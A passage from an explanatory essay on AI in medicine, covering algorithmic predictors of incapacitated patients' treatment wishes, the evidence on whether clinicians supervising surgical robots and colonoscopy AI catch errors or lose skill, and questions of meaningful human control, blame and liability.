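Some groups are at particular risk of this. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes the difference to both cultural preferences and historical mistrust. A program trained on such orders might correctly predict that a Black patient would want resuscitation. But the prediction would not show whether she valued every chance of life or expected doctors to give up on her too soon, which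 a good doctor would want to know. Language models also have biases of their own. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) found bias in GPT-4o's answers to a substantial share of questions on topics such as pain relief and advance care planning. The researchers wrote the questions to provoke bias, so the result shows that it exists but not how often it would occur in a hospital.

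Relatives and doctors are biased too, but researchers can run a program on thousands of test cases and compare its errors between groups. This is a good defense of using a program, provided somebody makes the comparison and publishes it. Most tests so far report overall accuracy, which would not reveal differences between groups.

Money could bias the use of a predictor even if the program were fair. Lamanna and Byrne count it as a benefit that hospitals could save the cost of tests and treatments that incapacitated patients would have declined. Sparing people unwanted treatment is good, but a hospital would then gain financially whenever the program predicted refusal. It could increase those gains by asking for a prediction only when treatment is expensive, or by requiring 60 per cent confidence to act on a predicted refusal but 90 per cent to act on a predicted acceptance. The patient can't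 object, so whoever pays for the treatment should not set the thresholds, and families should be able to see them.

### Relief for families, or their displacement

Deciding for an incapacitated patient can do the surrogate lasting harm. Klugman, a bioethicist, cites a review of 40 studies in which more than a third of surrogates suffered emotionally from having to make treatment decisions. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* describes a family who may soon have to choose whether a relative gets a breathing hole in her neck and a feeding tube, and who are trying to recall anything she said that would help. Lamanna and Byrne think a surrogate who ends life support may feel more at ease if the algorithm reached the same conclusion.

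That comfort depends on the prediction agreeing with what the family believes. It adds to a daughter's burden if she thinks her father would accept treatment and the program gives an 80 per cent chance that he would refuse. She may wonder for years whether she ignored his wishes if she overrules the program, or feel that she abandoned him to a machine if she follows it.

The Singapore study suggests that many people would give way to a program that disagreed with them. The program and the participant chose differently in 19 cases, and in nine of these the participant came to agree with the program. Some may have reconsidered, as a good conversation should encourage, and a few may just have been polite. But the participants were deciding about their own lives, on which they were the authority. A surrogate has to guess at someone else's wishes and will probably be easier to persuade.

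Families may also matter for reasons other than accuracy. Some people would rather have a wife decide, even wrongly, than have a program decide correctly. Shalowitz and colleagues themselves recommended studying whether relying on surrogates has benefits apart from accurate prediction. If a patient has said that she wants her husband to decide as he thinks best, following her wishes means listening to him, even if a program could predict her treatment preferences more accurately.

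### Evidence, tie-breaker or decider

Most proponents want the program's prediction to serve only as evidence. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the P4's designers, told Kusterbeck, reporting for Relias Media, that surrogates and doctors could consult the predictions and "give them some weight". The father's doctor should ask the daughter what she thinks, and why, before showing her the prediction, so that it doesn't influence her answer. Sim and colleagues used this order with their participants. The doctor should also tell her how well the program performs for people like her father, and whether it used anything he said.

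A program used as a tie-breaker has more power. Suppose the daughter has a brother who disagrees with her, and the hospital agrees to follow the program. Biller-Andorno and colleagues, whose criticism Earp and colleagues discuss, argue that a predictor used to settle disputes or to question surrogates should be demonstrably more accurate than the surrogates. Current predictors don't meet that standard, since most results are close to 70 per cent and the higher ones come from synthetic patients. Average accuracy may also overstate how well a program predicts in a dispute. Siblings who both knew their father well are more likely to disagree when the evidence about him is mixed, which also makes prediction harder for a program. In such a case a coin toss would be about as fair, without the risk that someone would mistake the result for their father's opinion.

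Klugman once suggested going further and taking people out of the decision altogether. A database of past patients would give the statistically likely choice, with no guilt and no need to educate a surrogate. He supported the idea with a very small study in which doctors using a computerised decision aid made the same choices as patients 84 per cent of the time. But the doctors were still using the aid, so the study didn't test a machine deciding alone.

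The best case for letting the machine decide concerns patients who have nobody to speak for them. Six of the 15 participants in Singapore couldn't name a person they trusted to act for them, and some imagined the program as a legal representative that would defend their wishes. Earp and colleagues argue that even a predictor no better than an average relative would give some information about such a patient's preferences when there would otherwise be none. That is a strong reason to consult a predictor but a weaker reason to let it decide, because a public guardian or hospital committee can read the prediction and still ask whether it fits the patient's condition.

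Other participants in Singapore preferred this arrangement, in which the program predicts what the patient would choose and a human approves the decision. But a guardian who has never met the patient has little to check the prediction against. A daughter can object that her father changed his mind after her mother died, but a stranger with ten minutes to read the file would probably just approve the prediction.

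## Whether a supervising human catches the machine's errors

A guardian who approves a program's prediction about a stranger can improve on it only if he can tell when it is wrong, and a surgeon supervising a milling robot is in much the same position. A supervisor has to notice the error, know what to do about it, and act before it does harm. Supervision can fail at any of these steps. The surgeon may not see that the cutter is 3 mm out of place. She may see it but not know whether stopping halfway through a cut is safer than letting the robot finish. Or she may know what to do but press the stop button half a second too late.

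*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites Sterz and colleagues, who argue that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, the self-control that a tired person lacks, and the motivation to do the job properly. Faas and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to supervise an AI that had graded student tests, and gave them twenty minutes for 82 answers, or just under fifteen seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for borderline cases or for the AI's known weaknesses, though the latter requires someone to have discovered those weaknesses already.

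Grading is very different from surgery, and these workshops recorded what people thought of the task, not how many errors they caught. Data on how many errors people catch is often missing for medical machines too. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain in *Humanwashing* that developers and regulators use the phrase "human in the loop" to reassure people without any evidence that the human changes the outcome.

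### Rare cases and lost practice

The best-known reason to doubt that supervision will work is the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Engineers automate the routine part of a job and leave people the cases the machine can't handle, which are rare and usually hard. But people learn to handle hard cases partly by doing routine ones. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the more the machine can do, the more the operator's skill and awareness of the situation decline, so she is least prepared for the cases where she is needed.

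A more reliable robot could leave knee surgeons less practised at taking over when it fails. Liow and colleagues had to abandon the TSolution One robot in 10 per cent of cases. A surgeon who used it for 200 knees a year would finish about twenty by hand, often taking over partway through. If a better robot failed in only 1 per cent of cases, she would finish two a year. The other 198 patients would be better off, but those two would have a surgeon with much less recent practice at operating by hand. A younger colleague who trained on the better robot might never have replaced many knees by hand.

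The argument gives a reason to expect skill to decline, but it doesn't show how fast, or whether the decline will be large enough to hurt anyone. Surgeons can practise on models, and some skills are worth losing if the machine hardly ever fails. Mitchell and colleagues write about AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer. Much of their evidence comes from programmers and office workers, so experiments are still needed to show whether clinicians lose skill.

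### Pairs compared with the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. To compare results across different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of the scores.

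People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent interval −0.39 to −0.07). In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. This arrangement is the simple form of oversight that Punzi and colleagues describe.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both partners (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time:

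| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. If so, supervision works best where there is least reason to give the task to a machine. A surgeon may do harm by correcting a robot that operates better than she does, though she can probably correct one that operates worse.

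These experiments tested older systems, mostly programs that classify or predict. Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI, which produces text or images, and finds the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, 95 per cent interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced this loss to −0.20.

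The update has its own weaknesses. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The update includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the models are probably a generation or more behind those in use in late 2026. Both analyses also compare each pair with whichever partner scored higher, which is slightly unfair to the pair because chance sometimes inflates the higher score.

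A more basic objection is that it may be wrong to compare the surgeon and machine together with whichever of them does better alone. If a hospital can't lawfully let a machine work alone, what matters to the patient is whether the surgeon does better with it than without it. On average, people do better with a machine's help. That is a good reason to use the machine, but it doesn't show that the surgeon makes the machine safer. Anyone who relies on a supervisor as a safeguard assumes that the machine would do more harm without her, and only a comparison with the machine alone can test that.

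Few of these tasks resemble supervising a surgical robot. In *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, Wilson, Natali and colleagues (2025) found comparatively few studies of clinicians using decision programs in realistic working conditions. The pooled averages therefore give reason to worry about supervision in general, but supervision of a particular robot could easily be an exception.

### When supervision does more harm than good

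A calculation with invented figures shows why a supervisor can make a good machine worse. Suppose a robot works in small steps, and every error harms the patient unless the surgeon stops it. She catches 70 per cent of the errors. She also wrongly interrupts 1 per cent of the correct steps, and half of those interruptions do harm, for instance by leaving a vessel half sealed. If *e* is the share of steps in which the robot errs, then:

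- harm without supervision = *e*
- harm with supervision = 0.3*e* + 0.005(1 − *e*)

The first term is the 30 per cent of errors she misses, and the second is the harm from stopping the robot when it was right. Supervision helps only if 0.7*e* is greater than 0.005(1 − *e*), so *e* must be above 0.005/0.705, or about 0.7 per cent.

| Robot's error rate | Harmful events in 10,000 steps, robot alone | Harmful events in 10,000 steps, supervised |
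|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 109 |
| 1% | 100 | about 80 |
| 0.7% | 70 | about 71 |
| 0.2% | 20 | about 56 |

The surgeon prevents nearly half the harm when the machine's error rate is 2 per cent, but almost triples the harm when the rate is 0.2 per cent, because she then has far fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct steps to interrupt.

The threshold changes a lot if one kind of harm is worse than the other. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a harmful interruption, supervision helps whenever the robot errs in more than about 0.07 per cent of steps. If stopping is harmless, supervision helps at almost any error rate, so a robot that can always pause with the tissue in a safe state doesn't need as accurate a supervisor. But stopping isn't always harmless. Some of Liow and colleagues' patients needed repeat surgery after their surgeons abandoned the robot.

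The surgeon may also become less alert as the robot improves, which the calculation leaves out. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that links prolonged use of automation to reduced vigilance and a weaker ability to recognise abnormalities. Suppose engineers halve the robot's error rate from 2 per cent to 1, and the surgeon, who now sees half as many errors, catches only 40 per cent of them instead of 70. She still misses 60 errors in 10,000 steps. Adding about 50 harmful interruptions brings the total to 109.5, against 109 with the worse robot, so patients gain nothing from the improvement. A less attentive surgeon might also interrupt fewer correct steps, which would recover some of the benefit.

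### Deferring to the machine

Supervisors can also miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. Anchoring is a related problem. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. The Singapore participants who changed their minds about resuscitation after reading a program's argument may have been influenced in this way.

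Colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, is a good place to look for such effects in clinicians. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen, and the doctor decides whether they are real and whether to remove them. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the rate was 44.7 per cent with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. But Zhou's own hospital found no significant difference when it tried such a system for three months.

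Doctors using AI also remove more tissue that they could have left alone. According to the review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, they remove 39 per cent more hyperplastic polyps, which may mean unnecessary procedures, laboratory costs and worry without preventing any cancer. This could happen because doctors accept the machine's suggestions too readily, or because careful doctors see more polyps and cannot tell from the screen which are harmless.

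A study that Zhou describes tracked people's eye movements as they watched colonoscopy videos. Their eyes travelled a significantly shorter distance when the AI was switched on, which suggests that AI changes how doctors search. They may have been searching more efficiently, or they may have been waiting for the machine to show them where to look, in which case they would be likely to miss whatever it missed.

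Neither finding comes from a clean test of automation bias. For that, researchers would have to give clinicians cases with deliberately wrong machine output and compare their answers with those of similar clinicians who never saw the output.

### Skill after the machine is switched off

The most discussed evidence that clinicians lose skill comes from a 2025 study of four Polish colonoscopy centres by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some examination dates but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of the 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval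 1.6 to 10.5).

A fall of about a fifth in three months would be alarming if the AI caused it, but the study was observational, and the patients before and after may have differed. The later group included more men, in whom doctors find adenomas more often, which makes the fall harder to explain. The researchers adjusted for such differences, and the association with AI remained. Zhou points out that they did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but not significantly. Doctors found slightly more cancers after the change (eight against six), though these numbers are too small to mean much.

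A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 followed doctors for longer and found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, recorded 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

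| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Once they no longer had it, their results were not significantly different from those before they used it, after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results barely changed at any stage.

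This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, the 95 per cent interval for the odds of finding a polyp after AI, relative to before, runs from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3 per cent to roughly 23, nearly as large a fall as the Polish one. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The two studies also measured slightly different things, because the Polish doctors still had AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up and may have had time to return to their old search habits.

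Other recent evidence tends to support the Norwegian findings. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that learning with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors, so a couple of talented ones could have produced the result. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the findings of a study by Okumura and colleagues a "reassuring signal". The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in only one study, the Polish one.

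AI may have weakened the Polish doctors' skill, but nobody has confirmed it. Surgical robots could pose a greater risk to skill. Colonoscopy AI marks a spot on a screen while the doctor still handles the instrument in every examination, but a milling robot does the cutting itself. A surgeon who always uses one gets no practice at cutting, and colonoscopy experiments can't show how quickly she would lose that skill.

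### A veto that comes too late

Even an alert and skilled supervisor needs time to react. Suppose a cutting tool moving at 10 mm per second is 3 mm from a blood vessel. It will reach the vessel in 0.3 seconds. If the surgeon takes 0.7 seconds to see the danger and press the stop button, and the robot takes another 0.1 seconds to stop, the tool travels 8 mm and ends up 5 mm beyond the near wall of the vessel.

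For her veto to work, the robot would have to keep at least 8 mm away from the vessel or slow to 3.75 mm per second whenever it came within 3 mm. Both would be reasonable near a major artery, but neither is always possible, since many operations require cutting right beside something important. Watching more closely would not help much, because she would still need time to react.

Limits set beforehand can prevent harm when a human veto would come too late. If the software checks the tool's position continuously and can stop it within 0.05 seconds, the tool travels only half a millimetre past the point where the software detects a problem. *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* (Cho, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes such virtual boundaries, which keep both the surgeon and the robot out of dangerous zones. The five gates in the rabbit experiment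 were another kind of limit, which made the machine wait for permission before any current flowed.

A boundary is reliable only if the software has located the anatomy accurately. If a surgeon sets it 1 mm in front of a vessel but the software's location for the whole anatomy is off by 2 mm, the boundary may lie behind the vessel wall. Errors of this size are realistic, since Cosendey and colleagues found that bone cuts on artificial knees were typically about 1.5 mm from the plan. Checking the software's location of the anatomy before the robot moves may therefore be the surgeon's most important act of supervision.

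### Checking the picture before the cut

A robot usually can't check for itself whether the scan is correctly matched to the patient's body, a step called registration. Cho and colleagues explain that surgeons working by hand notice small misalignments and compensate for them, while current robots typically carry out the plan without independently verifying the match.

In spine surgery, the software often has to line up flat X-ray images with a three-dimensional scan. Earlier research by Cho and colleagues tested whether people could judge the alignment by eye when the two images were displayed together in different ways. People could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough to be relied on. Research on the pelvis gave similar results. A surgeon who approves the alignment before a robot drills into the spine may therefore miss errors, however conscientious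 she is.

Software doesn't yet solve the problem. One program designed to verify such registrations automatically failed in more than 6 per cent of cases, even in the application it was built for. A person and a program could both check each registration. If the program missed 10 per cent of bad registrations and the person missed 40 per cent, only 4 per cent would get past both, provided their misses were independent. They probably wouldn't be, since both would be judging the same blurred X-ray.

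Surgeons do better when they can compare a virtual model with the real body in three dimensions. Cho and colleagues cite one study in which augmented reality, which overlays computer images on the surgeon's view, helped surgeons align the model with the body more precisely, a step called registration, and another in which it helped them target landmarks on the skull more accurately. They also warn that people perceive and behave differently when they feel that something is at stake, so laboratory results may not carry over to an operating room. Regulators have no standard measures for evaluating registration, according to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES.

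A more encouraging result comes from drilling holes for pedicle screws, which surgeons place through narrow bridges of bone close to the spinal cord. Chen and colleagues (2024) built a system in which the surgeon and robot share control of the drill. It shows the surgeon the planned path in augmented reality, lets her feel forces through the controls, and models where she is looking. Cho and colleagues report that it outperformed both full human control and full robot control.

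The surgeon and robot together outperformed the better of the two working alone, unlike the average pair in Vaccaro and colleagues' analyses. One likely reason is that the surgeon took part in the movement rather than only approving or rejecting what the robot did, so she would have known how the drilling was going and would already have been involved if she needed to take over. This is a single experimental system, however, and drilling into bone along a planned path is among the easier tasks to share. The result suggests that surgeons may contribute more by working with a robot than by watching it, but confirming this would require repeating the experiment with other surgeons and other tasks.

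### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most popular remedy is to have the machine show how confident it is, or explain its answer, so that the supervisor knows when to doubt it. In the 2024 analysis, neither confidence displays nor explanations significantly affected how well human-machine pairs performed. The 2026 update is slightly more favourable to explanations, because people gained more from generative AI when it explained its answers (p = 0.002). But this was one of many exploratory comparisons, uncorrected for multiple testing, and it measured improvement over people working alone. It doesn't show that explanations help people catch the mistakes of a machine that outperforms them.

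Confidence displays help only with errors about which the machine registers uncertainty, and the worst errors may be those it makes with high confidence. The displays seem more promising where researchers have checked the displayed confidence against real accuracy, as Cho and colleagues have started to do for registration. A machine can also use its confidence to adjust how much it does by itself. An experimental version of the STAR robot did this, which reduced the operator's working time compared with manual control and, according to Cho and colleagues, maintained safety. But the surgeon then gets control when the tissue is most confusing, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about. The surgeon would need a clear view and enough time before the handover.

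Forced pauses make the supervisor stop and think before the machine continues. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such "friction" at strategic points because, they argue, people slip into quick, automatic judgements when approval is routine. They draw mainly on research into how people think, so the proposal is reasoned but untested. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve too many requests stop reading them, so the number of pauses matters. A ten-second pause before each of the 17 tasks in SRT-H's gallbladder procedure would add less than three minutes, while the same pause before each of 10,000 small steps would add nearly 28 hours. Pauses make most sense before the few irreversible steps, such as cutting a duct, and only if the tissue is safe during the wait.

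An easier way to add friction is to ask for the human's judgement before showing the machine's output, as the father's doctor could do with the daughter. A surgeon could likewise write down where she thinks a tumour lies before seeing the robot's estimate, and look again if the two disagree. This works for planning but not during a fast movement.

The colonoscopy studies give only limited support to regular practice without the machine as a remedy for loss of skill. The Polish doctors were already examining some patients without AI, and their results on those patients got worse. If AI caused the decline, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it, at least over three months. Practice may need to include feedback so that doctors learn what they missed. Zhou's hospital monitors each doctor's detection rate and tries to help those with lower rates, which seems sensible with or without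 AI. Surgeons who use milling robots would probably need to practice taking over partway through an operation, since they would have to do so if the robot failed. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating supervisors so that nobody watches for too long. This is plausible but, like their forced pauses, has not yet been tested in operating rooms.

The remedy with the best support so far is to give the person and the machine different parts of the task, instead of having the person check everything the machine does. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis tried this with parts fixed in advance. Their pairs did somewhat better than the better partner alone (g = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be negative. In the 2026 update, pairs with some division of labour did significantly better than other pairs when each was compared with its better partner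 alone (p = 0.031). That comparison was exploratory too, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

Even when a surgeon and a machine divide the work, someone still has to notice if the machine fails at its part. But this division lets a hospital reserve the surgeon's attention for things she can judge well, such as whether the ligaments are balanced, and use preset limits and independent sensors for things she can't, such as a 2 mm shift in a fast-moving tool. To learn what its surgeons can judge well, the hospital would have to plant errors in simulated operations and measure how many the surgeons catch, how quickly they act, and how often they stop a robot that was working correctly.

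## Human control, responsibility and the law

Law and custom treat the surgeon as the person in control, even though a hospital may not know how many of a robot's errors its surgeons would catch. Whether that is fair depends on what counts as control. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that choose their own targets. In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 argued that someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information, does not have meaningful control of the weapon. A surgeon who has a stop button but can't tell when to press it may be in a similar position.

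### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing. They started from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which a person is responsible for an action if the way they decided on it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug fails this test because even a very good reason to stop would make no difference.

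Tracking applies this idea to a machine and its operators as one system. What they do must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is what they would have done if the circumstances had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that told wolves from huskies without a mistake. It did this by detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

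The gallbladder robot SRT-H may have a similar weakness, because its instructions refer only to a left and a right tube. If the left tube were the main bile duct, which must stay intact, the robot would probably still clip it.

Tracing requires that the machine's actions lead back to at least one person who understood what it could do and knew that they might have to answer for it. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, an interview study of doctors, quotes the original wording, which refers to "a proper moral understanding". The person who had this understanding need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely by the time he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would be driving.

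Suppose a surgeon supervises a robot that cuts out kidney tumours, and she can't interpret the neural network that plans the cuts. While she can see the tumour, she can recognise a bad cut and stop it, so she and the robot together track her reasons for operating. Once healthy tissue hides the tumour, she has nothing to compare the plan with, and the cut depends on what the network has learned. She can therefore lose meaningful control partway through an operation.

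It is also doubtful that the surgeon's case meets the tracing condition, which requires one person to understand both the machine and their own responsibility for what it does. The surgeon knows that she answers for the patient, but she can't predict the machine. An engineer at the manufacturer may know exactly when the network fails, but has never met the patient and doesn't expect to answer to her. The manufacturer could fix this by teaching surgeons how the robot fails.

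Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also think operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make such checks possible. A surgeon who never asked how the robot could fail would therefore bear some responsibility even if she could do nothing when it failed.

A care home can fail both conditions without any machine malfunctioning. For example, a manager might set a resident's bed sensor to alert staff only after he has been up for twenty minutes, because he walks steadily and hates interruptions. Two years later, the manager has left, the resident has fallen twice, and a new night carer has inherited the system. The setting made sense when the manager chose it, but it no longer tracks the reasons that apply to the resident. The carer knows about the falls but not the twenty-minute delay, and the manager who set the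 delay doesn't know about the falls. If the resident falls again and lies on the floor for nineteen minutes without an alert, responsibility seems to trace back to the manager, who left no note, or to the home, which never required a review. The carer had a duty to check the setting only if someone had given her the means to do so.

In this example, the resident wants privacy, his daughter wants him safe, and the home wants to manage with one carer at night. The conditions do not settle whose reasons the system should track, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the tracking condition can still disagree about this. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and serve bad ends, as might happen if a sensor faithfully tracked the home's wish to save money.

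### What a surgeon needs at each level of autonomy

In *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (2019), Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues worked out what such control demands of surgeons. Teleoperated robots are at level 0 on the autonomy scale they use. These robots steady the surgeon's hand and scale down her movements, and she can see whether the result is what she intended, so she has control by design.

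At level 1 the robot may resist the surgeon, for example when she moves an instrument towards a forbidden region. Ficuciello and colleagues think she must be able to override it, with enough time and information to make a considered judgement. If software has learned where the region is, instead of the surgeon marking it, she has to check it more often. The override has to be deliberate, because a boundary protects an artery from a slip of the hand only if a slip can't override it. Ficuciello and colleagues don't discuss the difficulty that a deliberate override takes time.

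At level 2 the surgeon picks a task and watches the robot do it. Ficuciello and colleagues put both Robodoc, which mills bone, and the bowel-stitching robot STAR at this level, but supervising STAR is harder because bowel moves less predictably. The surgeon has to look more often and judge whether the robot has adapted properly to each change. A single rule for all level 2 robots would therefore require too much attention to Robodoc or too little to STAR.

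At level 3 the robot proposes a strategy and the surgeon approves it. To approve it competently, she has to understand the reasons for it and compare it with the alternatives in the time available. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that robots may need to explain their plans. They expect this need to grow if robots start learning from their own strategies instead of surgeons', since a surgeon may then find nothing familiar in the plan.

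Ficuciello and colleagues also identify a conflict between control and access to care. Few surgeons can join tiny blood vessels under a microscope, and one reason to automate the task is to let less expert surgeons offer the operation. But perhaps only an expert can tell when the robot is doing it badly. If so, the robot will help least in hospitals without such experts, where it is most needed. They ask whether training could solve this and leave the question open. It might, since judging a stitch may be easier than making one.

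In their most radical suggestion, they raise the possibility of letting robots plan and carry out limited emergency tasks with no human veto. When an aneurysm bursts, for example, a robot might one day stabilise the patient faster than any surgeon could approve its plan. They describe removing the veto as giving up meaningful human control for the patient's benefit.

On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the hospital might not have to give up meaningful human control. Their conditions allow the relevant reasons to be those of designers or policy-makers, and the relevant understanding can come before the robot acts. Nobody approves each firing of a car's airbag, but engineers decided when it should fire and can answer for that decision. An emergency robot could meet the same standard if doctors had settled in advance when it should act, and if it reliably recognised those situations.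 By contrast, Ficuciello and colleagues hold that control is normally meaningful because the surgeon exercises judgement on the spot, so a robot that acts without that judgement needs an exception.

### How the work changes

In *A human in the loop in surgery automation*, Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2021) argue that human oversight will grow as robots become more autonomous, not shrink as some people worry. The surgeon performs less of the operation and oversees more of it, while support staff still position the patient and place the ports through which instruments enter. They wrote that most surgical robots were already at level 3, which is hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' finding that 42 of 49 were at level 1, but their argument doesn't depend on that claim.

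The argument convincingly describes what safe surgery would need, but it is weaker as a prediction because a hospital can need more oversight and not pay for it. People also sometimes stop watching a machine altogether once they trust it, as happened with the pacemaker.

*The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) argues that when the surgeon, the staff, the hospital and the manufacturer each contribute to an operation, harm can arise from the way their contributions interact, even if none of them has been incompetent. For example, a hospital's network might delay an image long enough for the robot to act on an old one, although the network and the robot both meet their own specifications.

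### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004. He argued that we traditionally hold a machine's operator or manufacturer responsible because they can predict and control what it does. But a machine that keeps learning in use can come to behave in ways that neither could have predicted, so blaming them would be unfair, and there is nobody else to blame.

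In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it would be wrong to use weapons that choose their own targets, because somebody must be answerable for deaths in war and nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths these weapons cause. The programmers may have warned that the weapon was unpredictable, the officer who launched it did not choose its target, and the weapon itself can't be meaningfully punished because it can't suffer.

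Both arguments need adjusting for medicine. The surgical policies in recent experiments learned from recordings before anyone used them on tissue, so their makers can test the finished version. The makers may be unable to predict what it will do in an unusual patient, but they can foresee that it will sometimes fail. Anyone who uses it despite that risk has made a choice, just as the drunk driver chose to drink. Sparrow's conclusion is less compelling for a patient who understood the risk and agreed to it than for a man with dementia who never agreed to a machine.

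Some harm will remain that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. This is already true of surgery, where patients can die of complications even when everyone has done their job well. A defender of the responsibility gap can answer that software is different, because a hidden fault may injure patients in every hospital that installed the same version. That is a good reason to make somebody responsible for finding such faults, but it doesn't mean that anyone deserves blame for the first injury.

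Madeleine Clare Elish described almost the reverse problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who rarely flew by hand at that height had to take over without warning. Many later accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

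Elish's case studies show that this happens, but not how often, and sometimes the nearest person really is at fault. A surgeon who ignores a clear warning because she is chatting shouldn't escape blame by pointing to the manufacturer. Ficuciello and colleagues sensibly suggest asking whether the surgeon carried out her supervisory duties properly and whether doing so might have prevented the harm. A surgeon who did everything required of her could use that record to shift the blame to others.

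This protects the supervisor only to the extent that a person could carry out the duties. If the manual tells her to watch the cutter continuously for ninety minutes, she will look away at some point, and a lawyer will be able to prove it. A duty that no one can fulfil makes her a crumple zone before the operation starts, because she is already in a position to be blamed if the machine fails.

### Who should pay

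An injured patient may want somebody to blame, but she also needs money for treatment and lost earnings. Courts and governments can provide that money without deciding who is to blame.

Under shared liability, several parties are responsible for the same injury. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose "Robo-Terms", modelled on the standard trade terms that set out who bears the risk at each stage of a shipment. The hospital and manufacturer would agree beforehand who is responsible for tasks such as calibrating the robot or installing an update, which would prevent many disputes later. But the patient isn't a party to the contract, and a large manufacturer could use its bargaining power to push most of the risk onto a small hospital.

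American courts have already spread some duties this way. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a case about an injury during prostate surgery with a da Vinci robot, the Washington Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital that bought the robot, not only the surgeon, about its dangers. The decision makes sense because the hospital decides which surgeons may use the robot and how much training they need first.

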